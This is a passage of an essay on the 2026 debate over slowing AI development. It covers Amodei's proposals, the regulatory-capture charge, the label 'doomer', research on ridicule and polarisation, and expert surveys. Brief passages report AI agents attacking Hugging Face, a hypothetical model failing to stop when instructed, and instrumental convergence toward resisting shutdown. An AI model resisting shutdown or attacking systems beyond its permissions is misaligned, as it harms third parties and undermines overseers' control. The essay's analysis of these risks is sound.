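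Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and said his company would also admit evaluators. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

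Republican leaders responded by invoking competition with China. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said only China was happy about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress hurried to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

Amodei didn't reject this concern. He wanted any slowdown to leave the United States ahead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. To that end, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A country with a comfortable lead loses less if it slows alone. Suppose such a lead raised the American payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1.5 in the example where racing against a slow rival has a payoff of 3. The United States would then do better to slow if it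 thought the chance of China slowing was more than one-third. Without the lead, that chance would have to be more than two-thirds.

But the same restrictions may make China less willing to slow. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) also reports that a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold others back. Chip controls could therefore reduce the United States' need for trust while also reducing the trust it has. Still, the quarrel didn't prevent all cooperation. Amodei's next essay welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

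### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, made a different objection. In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. He said the company's strategy was "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that rules could include thresholds to protect start-ups.

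In September 2026, Sacks replied "go ahead" to Amodei and Altman in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that their two companies were the frontier, so they could slow it without anyone's permission. Doing so would earn them goodwill, he said, while refusing would show everyone that they had only wanted rules that suited them. He also said that the companies already had good reasons to be careful, since a damaging cyberattack by their models could cost them a fortune in court.

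This is a fair test of sincerity, and better than guessing at commercial motives, but it is less convincing as a policy. Sacks advised the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but in the same post he told them to stop asking for antitrust relief to form "a cartel". Antitrust law exists to prevent the kind of agreement in which competitors hold back a product. Sacks also assumed that Google, Musk's xAI and the Chinese companies wouldn't catch up while the two leaders waited, yet he thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement.

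Anthropic has since partly passed the test. By the end of November it had begun working with outside evaluators, postponed some releases and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is a real setback in an industry that moves this fast, but a company could accept it for the publicity.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside audits and let the government block dangerous models. It would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global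 pact to keep humans in control. The companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay there was still no new law.

Sacks called the new plan "regulatory capture" too, this time because of its cost. He wrote that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. A $5 million audit would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue, but it might force a start-up with ten employees to close. To protect start-ups, lawmakers could apply the law only to the most powerful models, which few start-ups can afford to train, but that would leave out the smaller, downloadable models that many safety advocates also worry about.

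Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and that Casar responded to the essay with "Laws are better". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic's own success gives its rivals a reason to hurry. An American ban would remove that reason, but it would bind only companies within reach of American law, so its supporters, like Amodei, need an answer about China.

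## Labels and ridicule

Some people who oppose slowing AI development dismiss those who want a slowdown as "doomers" or "decels" instead of arguing about China or the cost of audits. Enthusiasts and sceptics get insulting names too. "Doomer", the most common of these labels, is older than the current argument about AI.

### From oil to AI

In the mid-2000s, members of internet forums worried about "peak oil", the point at which world oil production would reach its maximum and start to fall. The most pessimistic expected billions of deaths, because modern farming depends on fossil fuels, and were known on the forums as doomers. By July 2006 the word was familiar enough for a blogger called Doctor Doom to renounce it in Peak Oil Debunked's *307. CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006). Newspapers soon picked up the word, and in March 2008 Canada's *Globe and Mail* described a self-identified doomer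 who advised readers to eat lower on the food chain and consider not having children. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) quotes a *Toronto Star* article about "the high priests of the doomer set", who expected the 21st century to look much like the 18th.

Doctor Doom had fallen into "black despair" after reading a website that predicted the collapse of civilisation. The blogger divided doomers into fatalists, who thought nothing could be done, and "powerdowners", who had a plan for winding down industrial society and seemed to look forward to the result. Doctor Doom left both groups after finding mistakes in the website's reasoning. One mistake was to reject each alternative to oil because it couldn't replace oil alone, without considering the use of several together. Oil companies now produce more than they did in 2006, so the doomers' forecast was wrong, as was Doctor Doom's own guess that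 production was already at or near its peak.

People then began using the word about climate change. In July 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, published a paper online warning that society would soon collapse and that people should prepare to accept it. According to the environmental magazine Grist, Bendell counted more than a million downloads. Critics called this "doomism" and said it would make people give up. Climate scientists objected that Bendell had exaggerated the evidence about Arctic sea ice and methane. He made some corrections in 2020 and added that he couldn't prove collapse was certain.

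The critics were at least partly wrong about the paper's effect. Some readers in Britain quit their jobs and joined Extinction Rebellion. Bendell had not expected people to respond by trying to get arrested. But the association between doomers and giving up grew stronger. In September 2018, users of the forum 4chan began sharing a cartoon "doomer", a young man with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying.

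By 2023 the word "doomer" was common in arguments about AI. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studied AI safety researchers around San Francisco, says in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he never heard any of them call themselves that. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, calls the word "a group signifier". People who use it show which side they are on and which side they think the other person is on.

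### Three views with one name

In arguments about AI, "doomer" can mean someone who thinks extinction is possible, someone who thinks it is likely, or someone who thinks nothing can be done about it. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20% and wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is very likely if anyone builds superintelligence, and wants governments to forbid it. Hardly any prominent person in the debate holds the third view, although the 4chan cartoon brings it to mind. People who campaign for a treaty or spend their careers on safety research are still trying to prevent extinction.

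These views lead to different policies. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might want compulsory testing, someone who puts it at 90% might want a worldwide ban, and a fatalist might want no policy at all. The person who says 2% may have more in common with a cautious enthusiast than with either of the other two.

Because "doomer" covers all three views, a speaker can refute one and seem to have refuted the rest. "Nobody can know that AI will kill us" is a good reply to someone who claims to be certain, but it doesn't address Hubinger's view that a risk above 10% is intolerable even though AI will probably not kill everyone. The number of doomers also depends on the definition. If a doomer is anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility, the term covers a large part of the American public and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the 2023 statement. Altman was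 a doomer in this sense, yet OpenAI's policy chief blamed "the Doomers" after the April attack on Altman's home.

### Names for everyone else

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811 onwards. Many were skilled machine operators. They objected to employers who used new machines to cut wages and turn out shoddy cloth, and Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death. As an insult, "Luddite" now means someone who fears or can't understand technology. The insult doesn't fit an illustrator who uses software every day but objects, much as the original Luddites did, when a publisher uses AI to avoid paying her. Some critics of AI have therefore adopted the name. The journalist Brian Merchant defended the original movement in *Blood in the Machine* (2023).

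"Decel", short for "decelerationist", comes from the effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants people to build AI as quickly as possible. The word implies opposition to progress in general, which is a strange description of people like Amodei, who hopes that AI will cure diseases and wants limits on the pace of the most advanced models.

"Booster" does the same to enthusiasts. The word implies that they are selling something, yet it is used both for a radiologist who finds that AI helps her read scans and for an investor with a billion dollars at stake. Her evidence may be excellent whatever the investor's motives are.

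The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who used it for a language model that strings words together according to probability, without any reference to meaning. Sceptics then used it to put down people who were impressed by chatbots. Enthusiasts took it up too. In December 2022 Sam Altman posted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", and people now quote the phrase to mock sceptics whenever a model does something difficult. Both uses confuse whether a model understands anything with what it can do. Proving a hard theorem shows what a model can do, but philosophers can still argue about whether it understood the proof.

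Sceptics complain of mockery as much as anyone. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink*, an essay from early 2026, says that the other camps belittle them as ignorant and short-sighted. It then divides doomers into true believers and "grifters". Its serious argument is that fear of superintelligence helps companies justify racing to build it before China does. That argument doesn't depend on whether doomers are sincere, so the word "grifters" adds nothing to it. The essay also says there is "zero evidence" that AI will be able to improve itself without human direction. It points out that a team of coding agents had recently done a poor job of writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and calls a sudden leap from there to killing everyone "pure fantasy". By September an AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the compiler was no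 longer much of a guide to what AI could do.

### What a label does in an argument

Suppose an engineer tells a meeting that her company should test a model for another week because it twice failed to stop when instructed. A colleague says, "Don't be such a doomer." He hasn't disputed either incident or said why a week would be too long, but he has shifted the discussion from the model's behavior to her character. She'll probably feel that she has to explain that she isn't a doomer before she talks about the incidents again.

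The remark also affects everyone else in the room. Another engineer who noticed a third incident now knows he could be mocked for mentioning it. He may keep quiet, and the manager may conclude from his silence that only one person is worried.

Research on other subjects suggests that both effects are real. In studies published in 2013, Nadia Bashir and colleagues found that people were less willing to adopt environmentally friendly habits when the person recommending them fitted the stereotype of an angry activist, even though the recommendation was the same. People didn't want to be associated with that type of person. Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim reported in 2016 that students who wrongly thought their peers were unconcerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it, mainly because they expected to look incompetent. In 2000, Leslie Janes and James Olson tested more directly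 how ridicule affects people who only watch it. People who saw a video of someone making fun of another person then conformed more to what they believed others thought, and were more afraid of failing, than people who saw someone make fun of himself.

None of these researchers studied AI, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether calling someone a doomer changes what listeners think of that person's claim. The effect might be weaker in AI companies than in these studies because many employees there share the worry, or stronger because the label comes from people who can promote those employees.

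### In defence of labels and jokes

People need short names for groups they often mention. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal first puts "doomer" in quotation marks and a few paragraphs later writes simply of "the doomers", even while taking their worry seriously. "People who assign a substantial probability to human extinction from AI" is more accurate, but too long to repeat throughout a column. People with this worry haven't agreed on an alternative. "AI safety" now also covers work on fraud and faulty chatbots, and Yudkowsky's suggestion, "AI notkilleveryoneism", did not catch on.

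People can also adopt an insult as their own name. The *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" in 1906 to belittle women who campaigned for the vote, and the campaigners took it up. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, is trying something similar with "doomer". He welcomes listeners aboard "the Doom Train" in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. This works only for people who choose the label, and it may make the label harder to escape for those who don't.

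Ridicule can expose a bad argument faster than a patient rebuttal. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues published a spoof paper that claimed to prove machines could never be larger than humans. They argued that size is not a single quantity, since a snake is long but only a few inches tall, so it makes no sense to call a machine "bigger" than a person. They were mocking the argument that machines can't be more intelligent than humans because intelligence isn't a single quantity. The joke works because it copies the form of that argument and reaches an obviously false conclusion. Someone who disagrees can reply by explaining how intelligence differs from size.

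Calling the people who make the argument idiots would have given them nothing to reply to. Most ridicule mixes argument with insult, and a reader can usually tell how much argument it contains by taking out the insults and seeing what remains.

### The argument from failed prophecy

Much of the mockery of doomers rests on the argument that people have always predicted technological disaster and have always been wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) gives a careful version of it. It lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that were supposed to destroy civilisation, and remarks that the demand for such apocalypses is much greater than the supply.

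The article traces this way of thinking to the First World War. It finds almost no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After the war, writers throughout the West suddenly feared that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Many named no particular weapon and simply assumed that weapons would keep getting more powerful. In the novelist Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), poison gas kills the whole population of Europe. If people began to predict apocalypse because a war had shattered their faith in progress, their predictions may reflect their mood more than the weapons themselves.

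Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. Some of the history it recounts also weakens the case for mockery. Some writers of the 1920s and 1930s foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated what it would achieve. The fear also produced results, including a treaty in which the major powers limited their warships.

A lighter version of the argument cites quainter panics. *Existential risk? I don't get it* recalls warnings that lifts would cause brain fever, that recorded sound would harm babies and that the car was a "devil wagon". The writer finds the fear of AI similar but more intense, and accepts a duty to keep an open mind because some respected scientists share that fear. It is sensible to treat past panics as a reason for initial scepticism and still examine the scientists' arguments.

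The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, which gives one way to judge how much scepticism the record justifies. After *n* trials without the event, the chance on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). If 20 technologies have inspired fears of doom and none has ended civilisation, the rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5%, for the next one. This is less than half of Hubinger's estimate, but it's hardly a reason to laugh at him. The rule also treats every technology as equally dangerous, and people who worry about superintelligence deny that it's comparable to earlier technologies such as the lift.

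No one can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would look clean even if some of the dangers had been serious. Judging the dangers by that record is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be counted. Suppose that nuclear weapons had carried a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of the last 80 years. Humanity would have had about a 45% chance of surviving, and the survivors would be mocking 80 years of warnings as false alarms. Philosophers disagree about how much comfort survivors can take from having survived, but the fact that something hasn't happened yet is clearly weaker evidence about extinction than about events that leave people alive to record them, such as burglaries.

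This reply applies to little besides extinction, because mass starvation or the end of the oil age would have left plenty of people to record it. The forecasts of those events failed, and people who made them with great confidence deserve less trust now.

Other warnings proved right. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that nobody would notice until almost everyone was using it. Oil companies sold the fuel for decades, and it damaged children's brains around the world. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. The chairman of DuPont, which made the gases, reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale". Scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed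 to phase the gases out. Although these warnings were not about extinction, they show that an industry's ridicule is a poor guide to whether a danger is real.

The ozone layer also shows why counting failed prophecies is difficult. The worst never happened, largely because people believed the warning, but someone who looked only at the outcome might list it as a failed prophecy alongside the devil wagon. The millennium bug is harder to classify. Programmers spent years repairing software that couldn't handle the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Some countries that did less also had few problems, which suggests that the alarm was exaggerated, although they may have had fewer old computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A fair count would need a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were known, but people who argue about AI generally pick their examples afterwards.

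### What forecasters got wrong about AI

The argument from failed prophecy can also target individuals. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) points out that the profession is growing, and asks why anyone should trust politicians and activists to legislate based on predictions when Hinton got this one so wrong.

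Hinton has explained that he was wrong because hospitals ordered more scans as AI made them quicker and cheaper to read, and because he had based his picture of the whole profession on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. His error was mostly about medicine and economics, though he now also calls the prediction "way early". It is a good reason to distrust computer scientists who say that a job is about to disappear, but it is weaker evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligence, which is closer to Hinton's own field. If even Hinton can't foresee what AI will do, nobody else should feel sure that it will be harmless.

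One person's error is also weak evidence about forecasts in general. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that most people had expected too little progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Todd estimated that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

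| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
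| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The more than 1,000 researchers in the last row, who had all published at leading conferences, were off by 28 years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw AI's success in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

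The scoring has weaknesses. Todd chose which forecasts to include and was one of the forecasters. He had also earlier been accused of believing the companies' hype, so the result partly vindicates him. Progress in mathematics, coding and revenue may have common causes, in which case the table shows something closer to one large surprise than five separate ones. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high. But the errors are so large, and so nearly all in the same direction, that other reasonable choices would probably have given a similar result.

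But forecasts about what AI will be able to do are different from forecasts of disaster. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth, the job losses and the upheaval in daily life are. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on total output or employment so far, which is what most forecasters expected. The record therefore refutes the common claim that people always overestimate AI's progress, but it doesn't show that this progress will lead to disaster. It does make one part of the doomers' case more plausible, because they argue that AI will become very powerful before anyone has learned to control it.

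This makes some of the mockery look careless. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception" and compares their methods to "erotic Harry Potter fan fiction". Yudkowsky did write a long Harry Potter novel, but that has no bearing on what superintelligence would do. Mock's criticism of their political campaigning is more serious. Doomers told the American government that AI was the most important technology in history, and apparently didn't foresee that officials like the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would respond by demanding it for the armed forces. This criticism could be right even if everything they said about the danger was true.

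### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that fears of AI takeover are confused. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that such discussions ignored everything outside "the theater of the imagination". He said that parts of the movement had "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds. Apart from the insults, he makes one solid objection, that the doomers' conclusion depends on a long chain of doubtful assumptions.

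If an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 33% likely. With ten steps, it is about 11% likely. Pinker is right that people who find every step plausible can become far too confident in the conclusion. But 11% is roughly what Hubinger estimates, so the objection is much stronger against someone who is sure of doom than against someone who thinks it's a serious risk. There may also be several routes to disaster, in which case ruling out one would not rule out the others.

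In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*, calling such debates a spectator sport. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He still thought that doomsday scenarios confused intelligence with a desire to dominate. The dangers he took seriously were bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he wanted careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

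Alexander replied that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbade him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would have enjoyed reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watching him squirm. These remarks are contemptuous, even if they're funny, and they come before a long and detailed argument that many who enjoyed the duel joke may never have reached.

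Pinker had written that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can increase without limit. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one underlying factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests of skills as different as grammar, trivia and programming. He also reviews Pinker's record, including his doubts at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019 that the models would get much better. He ends his rebuttal with Garfinkel's spoof about oversized machines.

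Alexander clearly has the stronger case on whether AI will keep improving. The tests and the record Todd compiled support him, but they do less to answer Pinker's point about experiments. A superintelligence that designed a new drug might still have to wait two years to learn whether it worked, and test scores can't settle how much such delays would restrain it.

Greater intelligence also doesn't show that a machine would want to harm anyone, the point Pinker has stressed most. In a discussion of an earlier debate, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, one commenter complained that Pinker seemed not to know the standard reply, called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a machine might seek both without any lust for power. Pinker could answer that competent engineers would build machines that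 respect limits. In July OpenAI's engineers failed to do so, and their agents attacked Hugging Face without any sign of an urge to dominate. That supports the instrumental convergence argument, though an agent that hacks a website is far less capable than one that could defeat humanity.

The two men disagree less than one might expect from the insults. Both want outside controls on AI companies, and both worry about agents that escape supervision. They differ over how likely the worst outcome is and whether governments should slow development down. But the quarrel over manners took up a good deal of the public's attention. Shapira's podcast spent about three and a half minutes on whether Pinker owed anyone a debate and only slightly longer on Pinker's mistake about instrumental convergence.

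### Experiments on rudeness and ridicule

In the best-known experiment on rudeness in arguments about technology, Ashley Anderson and colleagues (2014) asked 1,183 Americans to read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill germs but may pollute water. Some of the readers' comments below the post supported the technology and others opposed it. Half the participants saw polite comments, and the other half saw the same points made rudely, for instance by calling anyone who couldn't see the benefits an idiot.

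The rude comments pushed people apart on how risky they thought nanosilver was, but did not change the average. Among those who read them, people who had disliked nanotechnology beforehand saw more risk and people who had liked it saw less, while the polite comments left the two groups closer together. Religious and less religious readers also moved apart. One explanation is that insults make people think of the issue as a fight between groups and defend their own side, a form of identity-protective cognition.

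Nanotechnology in 2014 was usefully like AI in that few people knew much about it and many had no firm opinion. But an effect found only within certain groups is more likely to be a fluke than one found across the whole sample, and this one has had too little direct replication. Later experiments have mostly measured other things. In a 2018 analysis, Anderson's team reported that the rude comments made readers think the neutral blog post was more biased. Hyunseo Hwang and colleagues (2014) found that people who saw a rude political argument online thought the public was more divided and expected less from public discussion. Leonie Rösner and colleagues (2016) had 253 people read a news article with comments. Rude comments gave them more hostile thoughts but didn't make them write ruder comments themselves.

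Rudeness can also hurt the person who uses it. Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka (2018) found that politicians who insulted their opponents lost approval, even among their own supporters. If this applies to debate about AI, executives who sneer at doomers may please a few loud allies but put off other people who already agreed with them.

The best experimental evidence in favour of ridicule comes from a study in Hungary by Gábor Orosz and colleagues (2016), in which 813 people listened to a conspiracy theory and then to one of several replies. Pointing out the theory's errors reduced belief in it, and so did mocking the people who believed it. Appealing to sympathy for the people the theory blamed had no effect. Ridicule may therefore work against a plainly false claim, but the experiment can't show that it works only against false claims. A listener who doesn't already know whether AI could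 cause extinction can't tell whether the claim being mocked is false.

### Whether online platforms reward contempt

Alexander writes that as soon as he challenged Pinker to a debate, podcasters and debating societies swamped him with offers to host it. They evidently expected the conflict to draw an audience, and research on social media suggests they were right.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2021) studied more than 2.7 million posts on Facebook and Twitter by American news organisations and members of Congress. For each additional word that referred to the opposing political side, the odds that people would share a post were about 67% higher. Such posts also drew many angry reactions. This doesn't prove that the words caused the sharing, because posts about opponents may differ in other ways, such as appearing during a scandal.

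Earlier work had found a similar pattern for moral outrage. William Brady and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame", was associated with about 20% more sharing. Jason Burton and colleagues (2021) did not find the pattern consistently in other sets of tweets, and showed that the same method could make it look as if tweets with more x's, y's and z's were shared more. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though Brady's team has found it again in later data.

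People seem to learn from these rewards. In another 2021 study, Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. Someone who gets four likes for a careful paragraph about AI risk and 4,000 for calling an opponent a "decel" may start posting more insults without noticing.

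The platforms' software adds to this. In February 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users with those they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Users didn't prefer the algorithm's political tweets. For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X. Feelings towards the opposing party changed slightly, becoming about two points warmer on a 100-point scale among people who saw less hostility and about two points colder among those who saw more.

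All this research concerns party politics and similar disputes, and nobody seems to have repeated it with posts about AI. The same incentives probably apply, since people arguing about AI use the same platforms and now have clear sides with names for each other. Still, Coxon's resignation posts reached a huge audience without making fun of anyone.

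## Group loyalty and party politics

Groups that mock each other may also disagree about what counts as evidence. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies identity-protective cognition, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion fits one's group. One voter's opinion about climate change has no measurable effect on the climate, but the voter can lose friends or customers over it if everyone nearby thinks the opposite. Agreeing with the neighbours is safer, so Kahan doesn't think people who judge evidence this way are stupid. But if everyone does it, a country may never agree on facts that all its citizens need.

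Kahan thinks Americans rarely divide by party over questions of fact. They don't divide over whether antibiotics cure infections, for example. Division occurs when people treat an opinion about a fact as a sign of which group someone belongs to, and opinions about AI could become signs of belonging to a profession as well as to a party.

### Skin cream and handguns

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea on 1,111 American adults. They first measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Then they described an invented study and asked what it showed. Some people saw these results for a new skin cream:

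| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have made things worse. Many people instead notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works. The researchers swapped the column headings for other participants, which made the cream look helpful.

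The remaining participants saw the same numbers as results from cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns, with headings about crime instead of rashes. The correct answer suited liberals in one version and conservatives in the other.

Numerate people did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, people were more likely to answer correctly when the data favoured their political side than when it didn't. This gap was about 45 percentage points among the most numerate and about 25 points among the less numerate. Kahan's explanation is that people who liked the tempting wrong answer stopped there, while people who disliked it looked again, and the numerate ones then found the mistake.

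Later researchers have confirmed only part of this. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 western Europeans a similar task about immigration. Politics again affected how people read the numbers, but the more numerate participants were no more divided than the others. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study with a plan published in advance, also failed to confirm that numeracy makes the bias worse. Some reported failures are open to dispute. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the site of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether one of them had really repeated the experiment.

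A rival explanation is that liberals and conservatives start with different beliefs about guns. A chemist who reads that a student has turned lead into gold will check the student's method more carefully than if the student had made table salt. She is right to do so, even though the claim doesn't threaten any group she belongs to. Likewise, someone who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that suggests the opposite.

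In three studies published in 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried to separate the effect of political identity from the effect of what people already believed about the facts. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence after the researchers accounted for those prior beliefs. Better reasoners relied more heavily on their prior beliefs, but not on their political identity. So group loyalty does seem to bias people, but there is little support for the well-known claim that it biases clever people most.

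### Camps among experts

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a researcher worried about extinction could see an early case of AI escaping control. A researcher of present harms could see a company being careless with other people's property. An engineer might blame a badly built test environment, and an illustrator might see another AI company taking other people's work. All four readings could be right, but each also supports something the person already wanted.

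Most people in this debate would lose something by changing sides. A researcher at a safety charity who decided that extinction was very unlikely might need a new job. A critic of the industry who decided it was likely would have to tell her friends that she agreed with Dario Amodei. In an interview quoted by Salon, Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known researchers of AI's present harms, calls talk of superintelligence a "machine-god narrative" that is "meant to distract us" from autonomous weapons, climate change and lost jobs. Her complaint about weapons is strong. But "meant" is a claim about motives, and people find such claims easier to believe about a rival group than about their own.

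Artists often have a more direct reason for their views. In October 2024 thousands of them signed a statement calling the unlicensed use of their work to train AI a threat to their livelihoods. An illustrator who has lost commissions to AI can object to it from her own experience. But her lost income has no bearing on whether language models can reason, and if she has strong opinions about that too, she may well have picked them up from the people around her.

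Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and thought the risk of catastrophe was overstated, while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The table gives average agreement by profession, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

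| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

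Field suspects much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the standard argument for why a machine might seek power. Only 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

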